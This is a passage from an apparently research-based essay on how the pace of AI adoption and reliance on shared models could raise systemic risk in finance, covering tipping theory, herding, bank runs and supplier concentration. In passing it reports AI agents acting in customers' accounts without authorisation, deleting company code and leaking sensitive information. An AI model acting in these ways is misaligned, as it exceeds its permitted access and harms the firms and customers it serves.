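Here x is the state of the system, λ is the outside condition and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed λ, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and a threshold at x = −λ + √μ, above which x grows without limit. When λ changes, both shift by the same amount, so no value of λ is more dangerous than another.

Now let λ rise at a steady rate r, and let y = x + λ, which gives the system's position relative to the moving threshold. The equation becomes:

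dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

The system can keep up only if there is a value at which y can settle, which requires r to be no greater than μ. Take μ = 1, so that the stable state is at y = −1 and the threshold is at y = 1. If r is 0.75, y settles at −0.5, so the system trails its stable state by a constant distance. If r is 1.1, y cannot settle and eventually crosses the threshold, even though the system would have been safe with λ held fixed at any value along the way. If λ changes by less than 2√μ in total, however, the system survives at any speed.

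Ashwin and colleagues also found the effect in a simple model of the Earth's heat balance. They varied how strongly the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature, always between the same starting and final values. The temperature recovered when the parameter controlling the speed of the change was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19.

Examples also come from outside climate science. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) mentions a type of nerve cell that fires when the voltage rises fast enough, not when it gets high enough. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, describe a near-blackout in England after a football semi-final in 1990. The grid's operators had prepared for high demand when the match ended, but they had not expected extra time and penalties, and when the match did end, demand rose too quickly for them to react. Ritchie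 and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor was how fast demand rose, not how high. They call this only "arguably" a case of rate-induced tipping, which seems right, since the grid did not fail.

Case A is close to this theory. Ashwin and colleagues begin with a system that closes a fixed proportion of its distance from a moving target. If the target moves steadily, the gap settles at the target's speed divided by the recovery rate. On the fast path, the gap would settle at 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 points, but adoption stops before it gets that large. They then add a distance beyond which the system no longer recovers. If Case A had such a limit at 30 points, the fast path would cross it in the tenth month and the slow path would never reach it.

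Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues apply the same equation for the lag to societies as well as ecosystems in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023). In their model, the stable state vanishes if the rate of outside change exceeds the speed of adaptation for long enough. They name AI as a possible case, writing that its development outpaces regulators and the economy's own adjustment by "many orders of magnitude". They don't model AI or give a measurement to support the comparison, and they discuss its development, not its adoption.

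Nobody appears to have shown rate-induced tipping for AI adoption, either in data or in a model fitted to data. That would require evidence of a threshold beyond which institutions don't recover, and an estimate of how fast they adapt. The theory also assumes that the outside condition changes regardless of what happens to the system. But institutions choose whether to adopt AI, and a bank whose lending model is causing trouble can stop expanding its use. The assumption fits better where competition leaves a firm little choice, but even then other firms may hold back after seeing that firm's problems.

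An experiment on bacteria shows another way speed can matter. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) reports on biologists who exposed hundreds of populations of *E. coli* to an antibiotic, raising the dose at a gradual, moderate or rapid rate. Some populations survived the highest dose because they had first acquired mutations that helped only at lower doses, which made later, life-saving mutations possible. When the dose rose rapidly, populations could not adapt in this way. A bank might similarly learn to spot a model's mistakes while the model only drafts notes, and need that skill later when the model approves loans. The analogy is imperfect because people can plan ahead, but it suggests that slow adoption could change which defences an institution develops as well as how many.

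*Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) finds that slowing environmental change may not be enough to save an ecosystem, because tipping may stop only when the rate is practically zero. Ritchie and colleagues show that a system approaching a critical level can also tip if the outside condition returns to its old value too quickly. If AI adoption behaved this way, suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals relied on could do damage that a gradual withdrawal would avoid.

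### When pace matters

Pace can change the total harm, and not just its timing, under any of four conditions:

1. **Capped capacity to adapt.** Institutions can add controls only at a limited rate, and adoption exceeds it.
2. **Disproportionate harm.** Harm grows faster than the control gap, as it may in tightly coupled systems, where one failure quickly sets off others.
3. **Irreversibility.** Some damage is permanent, and a slower rollout would prevent it or reveal the danger in time.
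4. **Simultaneous adoption.** Institutions adopt so close together that they can't learn from one another's mistakes.

Irreversible damage alone doesn't make pace important. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models workers who lose the ability to solve unfamiliar problems because AI does their searching and experimenting for them. Above a critical intensity of AI use, about 58 per cent of the maximum with the paper's illustrative numbers, this ability declines towards zero. Once it has fallen far enough, removing the AI doesn't restore it, and people have to rebuild it through retraining or protected practice.

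But the tipping point in Battu's model is a level of use, not a rate. Workers who start with high ability can move immediately to any level below it without triggering the collapse. If use rises above the tipping point and stays there, a slower increase only delays the loss. Pace would matter in this model only if the extra time let someone notice the decline and respond. The decline might be hard to notice, because performance on familiar tasks can stay good while the underlying ability falls.

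The best evidence on simultaneous adoption comes from two hospitals that installed the same software, which was not AI. Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, found that deaths rose at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh after it started using a computer system for ordering drugs. The hospital had installed the system in six days. According to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005), the unadjusted death rate rose from 2.8 to 6.57 per cent, and the researchers suggested that the extra time it took to give drugs through the system might be one reason.

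Before a second hospital installed the software in its children's intensive care unit, leaders from both hospitals worked out what had gone wrong at the first. The second hospital prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to obtain emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths there over the following 13 months. If both hospitals had switched in the same week, the second could not have learned from the first. The comparison is weak evidence about pace, because it involves only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, and neither study tested a slower installation.

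## Herding when institutions rely on similar models

Financial firms affect one another more directly than the two hospitals did, where the first hospital's problems with its new software did not harm patients at the second. When one bank sells an asset in a hurry, the price falls for every other bank that owns it, so a mistake does more damage if many firms make it on the same day.

Herding occurs when many actors make the same choice at once, because they copy each other or rely on similar information and models. Monoculture, the dominance of a few models, can cause herding without copying. Twenty funds that ignore one another will still sell together if they all follow the same model's sell signal.

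### From a shared model to a fire sale

Suppose those twenty funds use the model to read company news and pick shares. They feed it the same news, so they get similar signals, and over the months they come to own similar shares. Then one company publishes bad results, the model downgrades the whole industry, and all twenty funds try to sell their shares in that industry at once. There are few buyers, so prices drop.

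The drop forces further selling because many funds invest borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, and its lenders let it hold at most five times its own money in shares. If the shares lose 5 per cent, they are worth $95 million and the fund's own money is down to $15 million, so it may now hold only $75 million of shares. It has to sell $20 million worth, about a fifth of what it owns, whatever its model recommends. Economists call this forced selling a fire sale, and it lowers the price again and pushes other funds over their limits.

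AI is involved only in the first half of this chain. Fire sales happened long before AI, and the Bank of England describes herding as an old risk that AI could make worse. In its 2025 analysis, the Bank suggests that firms might hold similar positions because they use the same few models or the same data, or because they independently settle on very similar designs. A similar but slower process could occur in lending if banks that shared a faulty lending model all lost money on the same kind of loan and then cut back lending to everyone.

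The Bank also gives reasons AI might steady markets. Firms with better risk management would be less likely to be forced sellers, and investment managers could tailor portfolios to each client, which would make holdings more varied. It doesn't say which effects will be larger.

### How shared errors raise the chance of joint failure

A shared model can make firms far more likely to fail together without making any single firm less reliable. Suppose ten banks each have a 5 per cent chance of making a serious lending error in any year. If the errors are independent, five or more banks will make such an error in the same year about once every 15,700 years.

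Now suppose all ten banks build on the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flaw that hits all of them. Each bank's total risk is still 5 per cent a year, with the rest coming from its own data and staff. But at least five banks go wrong together about once a century. If the shared model accounted for all of the risk, they would do so about once every 20 years.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
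|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank's chance of an error in a year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of banks in error per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Years in which no bank makes an error | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| Years in which five or more do | 1 in 15,700 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference between the columns. The average number of errors is also the same, so monoculture increases total harm only if ten failures in one year are worse than ten failures spread over twenty years. They usually are worse in banking, because the remaining banks, like the nearby hospitals in the earlier example, can take on only a limited number of customers.

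The third row of the table shows that sharing a model makes trouble-free years more common. Judging safety by experience can therefore be misleading, because a sector that is converging on one model may look as if it is getting safer.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general version of this result for AI agents built on one underlying model. Normally the average loss per agent in the worst cases shrinks as the number of agents grows, because their separate losses average out. With a shared model, it can't shrink below a certain floor, no matter how many agents there are. They also show that agents can acquire a common weakness without any shared shock if they defer to one another more under stress. Their numbers are illustrative, and they don't estimate how high the floor is in practice.

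### A model of AI and bank runs

The calculation treats errors as accidents, but in a crisis people also react to what they expect others to do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models this as a game in which many traders, some human and some AI, each decide whether to run (sell an asset or withdraw money) or stay. A crisis happens if the share who run is larger than the system's resilience, θ, a number between 0 and 1.

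A trader who runs gets nothing. One who stays pays a cost c and, if there is no crisis, receives a larger benefit b. The decisions are strategic complements, so each trader has more reason to run when others are running. Each trader sees only a slightly inaccurate private signal of θ and runs if the signal is low enough.

The trader right on the borderline has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share from none to all as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. That equals zero, the value of running, when:

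θ* = c/b

There is a crisis whenever resilience is below θ*.

Danielsson and Uthemann then add AI to the model in three ways. First, they assume that AI traders have more accurate private signals. This doesn't change θ*, but it makes the outcome closer to all or nothing. Fewer traders run needlessly when the system is sound, and nearly all of them run when it isn't.

AI traders also rely more on common information, since developers train them on similar data and build them in similar ways. If the common information is accurate enough compared with the private signals, the game no longer has a single outcome. At the same level of resilience, everyone might stay or everyone might run, depending on what they expect others to do. A small piece of shared news, even if false, could then determine which happens.

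The third change is speed. A human who tries to run succeeds only with probability p, because others may get there first, while an AI trader always succeeds. If μ is the share of traders that are AI, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The part in square brackets is the share of traders who would manage to get out if everyone tried to. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With only human traders, a crisis happens if resilience is below 0.30. The threshold rises to 0.40 if half the traders are AI, and to 0.50 if all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would therefore avoid a crisis if all its traders were human, but not if half were AI.

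In this model, slow humans protect the system because some of them fail to get out. AI traders are assumed to always get out, however many of them try. That assumption fits bank deposits fairly well, since a bank pays out until its cash is gone. It fits shares less well, because every seller needs a buyer and fast sellers would get in one another's way. For shares, the threshold would therefore rise by less than the formula implies.

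This third mechanism concerns how fast AI operates, and μ is the level of adoption. Danielsson and Uthemann open by mentioning the rapid adoption of AI, but their equations don't include its pace. A market where AI traders' share rose from zero to half in six months has the same threshold as one where this took twenty years.

### Central banks' warnings and simulations

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns in Milan in November 2026 in his *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026), he said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets more widely. He added that generative AI was not yet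 widely used for autonomous trading.

He also warned about deposits. An AI agent acting for a bank customer might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs that the bank is in trouble, and move the money by itself. Banks rely on most customers being slow to do this. If agents did it for customers, banks and regulators would have less time to respond. Large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them.

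The trading warning is about similarity between models, and would hold even if they traded slowly. The deposit warning is mainly about speed of operation. It doesn't require a shared model, because agents from ten different developers could all detect that the same bank was in trouble. It becomes more serious as more customers have agents, which corresponds to raising μ, the share of AI traders, in Danielsson and Uthemann's formula. Neither warning depends on how quickly customers acquired their agents.

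The Bank of England notes that market participants ranked herding first when the International Monetary Fund asked them about the risks of generative AI in capital markets. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the contacts whom the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk, but their worries were cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a possible fall in AI profits rather than herding. Both surveys collected opinions about the future from people who have seen very little autonomous trading by language models.

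The Bank of England is now trying to produce its own evidence. The simulations that Breeden promised Parliament are part of *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, especially under stress. Breeden has said the work could also test whether developers should build public policy goals into trading agents. As of June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had not published results.

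Researchers from the Bundesbank, the European Central Bank and two universities have already published a smaller simulation. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a fund that would fail if too many did so. They tried both Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and resembles some trading algorithms, and language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation.

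All the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the fund was sound. During training, staying invested had sometimes cost them everything, while withdrawing always earned a small amount. After each loss, an investor valued staying less. Each investor learned the same excessive caution separately, without needing to copy the others.

The language models never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund was neither clearly sound nor clearly doomed, some withdrew and others stayed, although the models were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows two outcomes in that situation, and the models predicted different ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the monoculture argument, in which identical models always act identically. But when the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' predictions converged and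 they took the same action.

### Whether language models herd

The best-known experiment on copying found that language models copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies with language models in place of human traders. Participants in these studies trade one after another. Each gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees the earlier trades, and must choose whether to trust the hint or follow the crowd.

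The models followed their own information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, against 46 to 51 per cent for humans. Cascades, in which traders disregard their own information, made up 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for humans. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But they also found that the models had inherited some human biases and could be made to herd when told to maximise profit. Herding is sometimes the right choice, because earlier trades can contain better information than a trader's own.

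This is good evidence against one cause of herding, but it largely doesn't address monoculture. In slides about the research, Lee (2026) defines herding as ignoring private information to follow the market, and lists monoculture as a separate reason trades might be correlated. In the experiment, each trader gets a different hint. If twenty funds asked the same model to interpret the same news, their "private" information would be nearly the same, and a model that followed it would lead them all to the same trade. The independence that makes the models look safe in the laboratory might then not prevent correlated trades.

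The similarity between different models therefore matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which makes agreement more likely. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

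Goel, Strüber and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes became more alike as their capability rose. Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers designed a measure that counts only the overlap in mistakes beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

Both studies used test questions or hiring, not trading, and neither shows that shared mistakes would lead to shared losses. They do weaken the idea that firms can protect themselves by buying from different suppliers. They also make it harder to separate integration from capability, because better models' errors may be more correlated. In the example of the ten banks, suppose a better model halved each bank's chance of an error from 5 to 2.5 per cent, while the shared part rose from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Each bank would be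 safer, but joint failures would be about 50 per cent more common.

Using a variety of models doesn't always stabilize markets either. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets, alone and in mixtures. Prices in mixed markets could swing widely without any outside shock, and agents that raised their own profits sometimes made prices more volatile. A market with several kinds of AI trader would avoid a single shared flaw, but could still be unstable because of how the traders respond to one another.

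### What fund filings show

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, tried to check laboratory results against real markets using documents that American investment advisers file with the regulator. They classified 1,067 advisers by whether their brochures said they used AI or machine learning in investment research or decisions. The brochures of 163 advisers said they did, those of 868 did not, and those of 36 were unclear.

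They then compared pairs of funds whose advisers both disclosed AI use with pairs where neither adviser did. If AI makes funds behave alike, returns should move together more closely in the pairs whose advisers disclosed it. The usable sample had 601 funds from 34 disclosing advisers and 1,422 funds from 168 others. They adjusted for fund size and overlap in holdings.

Returns in the AI pairs moved together slightly less. The estimated difference was −0.14 on a transformed scale for correlations (95 per cent interval −0.32 to 0.04). If a typical pair of funds without AI had a correlation of 0.80, this implies a correlation of about 0.74 for an AI pair, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.81. The study therefore found no clear difference, and a large increase looks unlikely when funds are labelled this way.

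The worry is about selling in a crisis, which ordinary months may not reveal. Meng and Chen also examined three periods of market stress. For the shares each fund owned before the period, they measured the proportion of other funds in its group, weighted by size, that sold those shares heavily. The proportion was higher in the AI group in all three periods.

| Period of stress | Extra overlap in selling among AI-disclosing funds | 95% interval |
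|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1.6 percentage points | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| August 2024 | 4.1 percentage points | −0.3 to 6.8 |
| April 2025 | 3.3 percentage points | −1.6 to 6.3 |

All three intervals include zero, so the extra overlap may be due to chance. They also include increases of six points, which could matter in a falling market. Less similar returns in normal times are compatible with more similar selling in bad times, but these data can't establish that selling is more similar in bad times.

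The labels are a serious weakness. Meng and Chen had another AI model, Qwen3-235B, apply the same rule to the same passages, and its agreement with the original labels was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had decided in advance that anything under 0.60 would be a sign that the measure was not robust. With the new labels, the returns of AI pairs moved together clearly less (interval −0.47 to −0.09).

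The labels also come from current brochures, so an adviser in the AI group may not have used AI in March 2020. Two advisers who both disclose AI may use different models. The comparison of returns controls for overlap in holdings, so it would miss part of the effect if AI led funds to buy the same shares. Meng and Chen say they are describing groups of advisers who disclose AI use, not measuring the effect of a common model.

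Portfolios can become more alike for reasons other than shared algorithms. In their data, the portfolios of 1,556 large investment managers became about 30 per cent more similar to the managers' combined portfolio between 2013–14 and mid-2025. Without the ten largest stocks, the increase was about 8 per cent, so most of it came from a few very large companies.

### What pace adds to the adoption level

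All this evidence compares more AI with less, or similar models with dissimilar ones. Nobody has compared markets that reached the same level of adoption at different speeds. There are three reasons to think speed would matter, but each has a weakness.

Fast adoption may leave less time for different suppliers to emerge. Suppose the 60 banks in the earlier example choose at random among the lending models on sale. There are two suppliers in the first year, and two more enter each year. If all the banks choose in the first year, any two of them have about a 50 per cent chance of sharing a model. If 15 banks choose each year for four years, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, and the largest supplier has about 16 banks instead of 30.

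This assumes that banks never switch suppliers and that demand doesn't affect when suppliers enter the market. Rapid adoption by banks might attract new suppliers sooner. The findings on correlated errors also suggest that eight suppliers would provide less protection than they would if their errors were independent.

Slow adoption could even reduce variety, because copying takes time. In the laboratory studies, traders can follow the crowd only because others have traded before them. If 60 banks all chose a supplier in the same month, they couldn't copy one another. If they chose over four years, the later banks would see which supplier was ahead and might decide it was the safe choice, especially if they expected a regulator to accept it more easily. We would need evidence to tell whether this effect is stronger than the effect of new suppliers arriving, and the answer may differ between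 industries.

Banks that adopt at the same time are also likely to install the same version of a model, with the same gaps in its training data. Staggered adoption would leave a mixture of versions in use, so a flaw in one would affect fewer banks. Supervisors would also have longer to compare loan losses at banks with the model against those at similar banks without it. But many customers use AI models over the internet, and the supplier can update the model for all of them on the same day. Banks using the model this way would then all have the same version, however gradually they had signed up.

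The third reason is that a sector that adopts quickly is less likely to face a downturn before it depends heavily on the model. Suppose a downturn has a 12.5 per cent chance of starting in any year. If the 60 banks adopt the model evenly over one year, the chance that a downturn starts before half of them have it is about 6 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent if they adopt it evenly over four years.

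Danielsson and Uthemann explain why missing that early test could be harmful. Firms come to trust AI because it does well at simple, repetitive tasks, and then give it more important ones. But AI learns from past data, each financial crisis differs from the last, and nobody can know in advance how the authorities will respond. AI is therefore least reliable when the decisions matter most. A long calm spell would make this worse by letting firms build up trust without testing it, and in the table of shared errors, monoculture makes calm spells more common.

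Even so, the banks would learn more about some faults than others from an early downturn. It would reveal that a model misjudges borrowers in a recession, because that happens whether one bank uses it or sixty. But it might not reveal herding. If only ten funds follow a trading model when the market turns, other investors can buy what they sell, and the model may still have a good record afterward. The danger appears only when too few other investors are left to buy, and by then adoption is already high.

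Much of this could be tested. Meng and Chen call for supervisors to record when each firm deployed its AI, which model it used, for which decisions, and how often staff overruled it. With those records, researchers could compare firms that came to depend on a common model within one year with firms that reached the same level of dependence over four years, and see which group sold in more similar ways during the next shock. They could get an answer sooner from a simulation that replaces rule-based portfolio managers with language models quickly in some runs and slowly in others. BIS plans to compare the two types of manager in Project Logos, but its published aims don't include varying how fast one replaces the other.

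## Dependence on few providers and the loss of fallbacks

If an AI supplier's service stops, the firms that share it can get into trouble together, even if the supplier's model never makes a mistake. The damage depends on whether the firms can still do the work some other way. If they can't, they have become brittle, meaning that the failure of one part leaves them with no working fallback.

### How a fallback disappears

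Suppose a mortgage lender pays for an AI service to read payslips and bank statements and work out what each applicant can afford. For the first few months, staff also do the checks by hand. The results match, so the lender moves the staff to other jobs and lets the licence for its old software lapse. Both decisions save money, and neither makes the AI service less reliable.

Other departments then start using the service's output. The fraud team uses the income figures, the call centre uses the output to give quotes, and the finance department plans its borrowing around the daily totals. Probably nobody has a full list of these uses. When the service goes down, all this work stops at once, and the people who used to do the checks by hand are working elsewhere. If most lenders have made the same choices and use the same supplier, house sales stall across the country.

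A model can do similar harm without an outage if its answers get worse while it goes on responding promptly and in the right format. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. It can happen when a supplier alters its model or when a lender's customers change. British regulators require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they could accept, for each important service. Shelby points out that a tolerance measured in hours of downtime would not detect this kind of failure. A lender could therefore have a good fallback and not realise that it should be using it.

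Shelby also separates trustworthiness from resilience. A firm can check that its AI is accurate, fair and well documented and still rely on one supplier, with no rehearsed way to carry on without it. Resilience is also largely separate from capability. An outage stops as much lending with a mediocre document reader as with an excellent one, although lenders are more likely to hand the whole job to the excellent one.

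### Criticality, concentration and substitutability

The Financial Stability Board uses three main criteria to judge how dangerous a dependence is. An AI service is critical to a firm if its failure could significantly impair the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Concentration is the reliance of many firms on one or a few suppliers. Substitutability is how easily and quickly a firm could replace the service, which authorities can estimate from the cost and time of switching. None of these is necessarily a systemic risk by itself. For example, if every bank bought the same newsletter-writing tool from the same company, an outage would only delay some newsletters.

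Whether a supplier can be replaced is harder to judge for a whole sector than for one firm. Suppose two suppliers each serve 30 of the 60 banks in the earlier example, and each has spare computing power for ten more. Each bank's contingency plan is to move to the other supplier within a day, which any one bank could do. But if one supplier fails, all 30 of its banks will need to move, and the other will have room for only ten.

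The Board's case study of generative AI divides the supply chain into five layers: computer chips, cloud computing, training data, trained models, and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominate cloud computing. A bank that buys models from two developers may therefore still depend on one cloud company or chip maker with which it has no contract. Cloud companies are also moving into chips and models and selling them as a bundle, which makes AI easier to install but makes it harder for customers to switch providers.

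Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so a bank can keep a copy on its own computers and go on using it if the developer closes down. The Board thinks such models could reduce dependence on particular suppliers, though it reported in October 2025 that closed models were more widely used. It also warns that a firm with too many suppliers may find its systems too complicated to manage.

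British surveys give some idea of how fast dependence is growing. According to the Board, the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models made up 18 per cent of all the suppliers financial firms named in 2022 and 44 per cent in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Among the systems firms rated as highly material, meaning most important to them, the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent.

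The number of highly material systems also rose over those two years. Together, these figures imply that the number of important systems from outside suppliers grew by more than half, although some of that may reflect changes in which firms answered. This is one of the few available measures of pace that accounts for depth of integration. Most AI from outside suppliers is still fairly unimportant, however, and only about one in ten of these systems is now highly material. Across all systems, the highly material share fell from 16 to 7 per cent because firms added so many minor ones.

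Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. In the same survey, 77 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of their own systems, but only 24 per cent said the same of outside ones. For outside systems, 81 per cent relied on supplier assurances and contracts. A bank may receive compensation under its contract after an outage, but it would still need another way to process mortgages during the outage.

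### Two kinds of outage

In October 2025 a major failure of cloud infrastructure hit numerous financial firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In the law firm's view, this showed how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers. Although the failure was not in an AI model, many AI services run on the same clouds and would go down with them.

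The case is better evidence that dependence is dangerous than that pace is. Financial firms had been moving to the cloud for many years and had time to learn from earlier failures, but one outage still affected a large number of them, so slow adoption doesn't guarantee that firms will keep enough fallbacks. Slow adoption may have helped some firms, but showing that would require records of when each firm retired its old systems, when it last practised working without the supplier, and how long its services were down.

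Failures of an AI service also provide some evidence. A 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which the Financial Stability Board cites, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with differences in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Enough investors apparently relied on the chatbot for its absence to show up in market data. This is much less serious than a bank being unable to operate, but it does suggest that a market can come to depend on a service before any authority has classed it as critical.

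### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties, however carefully people run them and "no matter how effective conventional safety devices are". The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is little slack, in time or in spare capacity, for noticing an error and dealing with it. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine faster than the operators can understand them.

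The mortgage lender became more complex when the fraud team and the call centre started relying on the income figures, and more tightly coupled when the staff who could have filled in moved to other jobs.

Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026) applies the theory to AI. Firms are putting AI agents into systems that Perrow would already have expected to fail, and the agents act faster than people can step in. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to be a permanent feature of the economy. In early incidents, agents have deleted companies' code or leaked sensitive information. These incidents have mostly cost little and hurt the firms that caused them, but Jackson doesn't assume that this will last.

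He sets out four scenarios. In the first, accidents are small and the benefits of AI far exceed their cost. In the second, accidents are frequent or large enough to cancel most of the benefits. In the third, the costs slightly exceed the benefits. In the fourth, where accidents at one firm or in one country keep hitting others, the costs overwhelm the benefits.

Jackson uses the middle two scenarios to argue that a firm or country that gets advanced AI late can overtake one that got it early. He judges adopters by their total benefit minus accident costs, and compares an early adopter with a later one whose accident costs are 5 per cent lower. His charts aren't based on real data. The table applies invented numbers to the same set-up, with AI bringing each adopter benefits of 100 a year and the later one starting two years after the first.

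| Early adopter's accident costs per year | Early adopter's net benefit per year | Later adopter's net benefit per year | When the later adopter overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | After 12 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

So the argument is strong if accidents consume nearly all the benefits of AI, but weak if they consume half. Forty-two years is too long to wait for a return on caution. In the last row, the later adopter profits while the early adopter loses money, but only if the early adopter's costs are between 100 and about 105 per cent of the benefits. Above that range, both lose money and the best choice is not to adopt.

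The 5 per cent saving is an assumption, which is a bigger problem for using this as an argument about pace. If the early adopter had invested in the same resilience, no later adopter would ever catch up with it. Jackson suggests that later adopters might have lower costs because they can watch what goes wrong for others and because the technology matures while they wait. The second hospital in the earlier example benefited in this way. But both reasons concern when an organisation starts, not how fast it then proceeds. A bank could wait two years and then switch everything over in a weekend. Later adopters also can't learn from others' problems unless some organisation goes first.

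Perrow's theory doesn't depend on pace either. Complexity and coupling describe a system as it is now, so two banks with identical systems would be equally prone to accidents even if one took ten years to build its system and the other took one. Pace would matter if hurried firms ended up with less slack. That seems likely enough, but neither Perrow's theory nor Jackson's paper establishes it. Slow integration could also make a system more complex, because every backup adds parts and connections. A bank that spent ten years adding a second supplier, a third, and software to switch between them might have made its system harder to understand.

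Jackson's case for resilience still holds. He argues for limiting the spread of accidents and recovering from them quickly, which would be worth doing at any pace of adoption. A country that did this well could safely adopt AI faster.

### Advice to the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for dangers to the European Union's financial system as a whole. In December 2025 its scientific advisory committee published an analysis of AI by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues. They start from five familiar sources of systemic risk:

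- liquidity mismatch, where a firm owes money that people can demand at once but owns assets that take time to sell
- common exposures, where many firms face the same risk
- interconnectedness
- lack of substitutability
- leverage, or heavy borrowing

They then ask which of these sources each feature of AI could make worse. A few AI suppliers would become heavily connected points in the financial system, and the cost of building a large model would discourage anyone from replacing them. People who trust AI too much may give it tasks it wasn't designed for and neglect other sources of information, leaving fewer alternatives when it fails.

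Cecchetti and colleagues also describe two ways to lose a supplier without any equipment failing. A court could rule that a developer had trained its model unlawfully on copyrighted or private data, which might make the model unusable. Or users might abandon the model, because people tend to stop using an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. A bank's backup servers would not help in either case, since they would be running the same model.

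The study includes speed in its list of features, but this refers to how fast AI trades and reacts. It cites the rapid increase in AI use as a reason for the research, but doesn't include the pace of adoption among the features it analyses. The study carefully maps what could happen but doesn't measure how likely any of it is.

Their most urgent recommendation is that regulators recalibrate how much capital and liquidity firms must hold. They believe that adjusting existing tools is probably enough to keep the system resilient, but they also say that concentration among AI suppliers may call for changes beyond the current framework. The second view looks more convincing for lost fallbacks, because a bank with enough capital to survive a loss still can't process mortgages while its supplier is down. They also suggest that AI suppliers should lose money when their products cause harm, which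 would at least give suppliers a reason to prevent outages.

### Britain's critical third parties

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks and left them to manage their own suppliers. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee designated suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that these suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during a major incident. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

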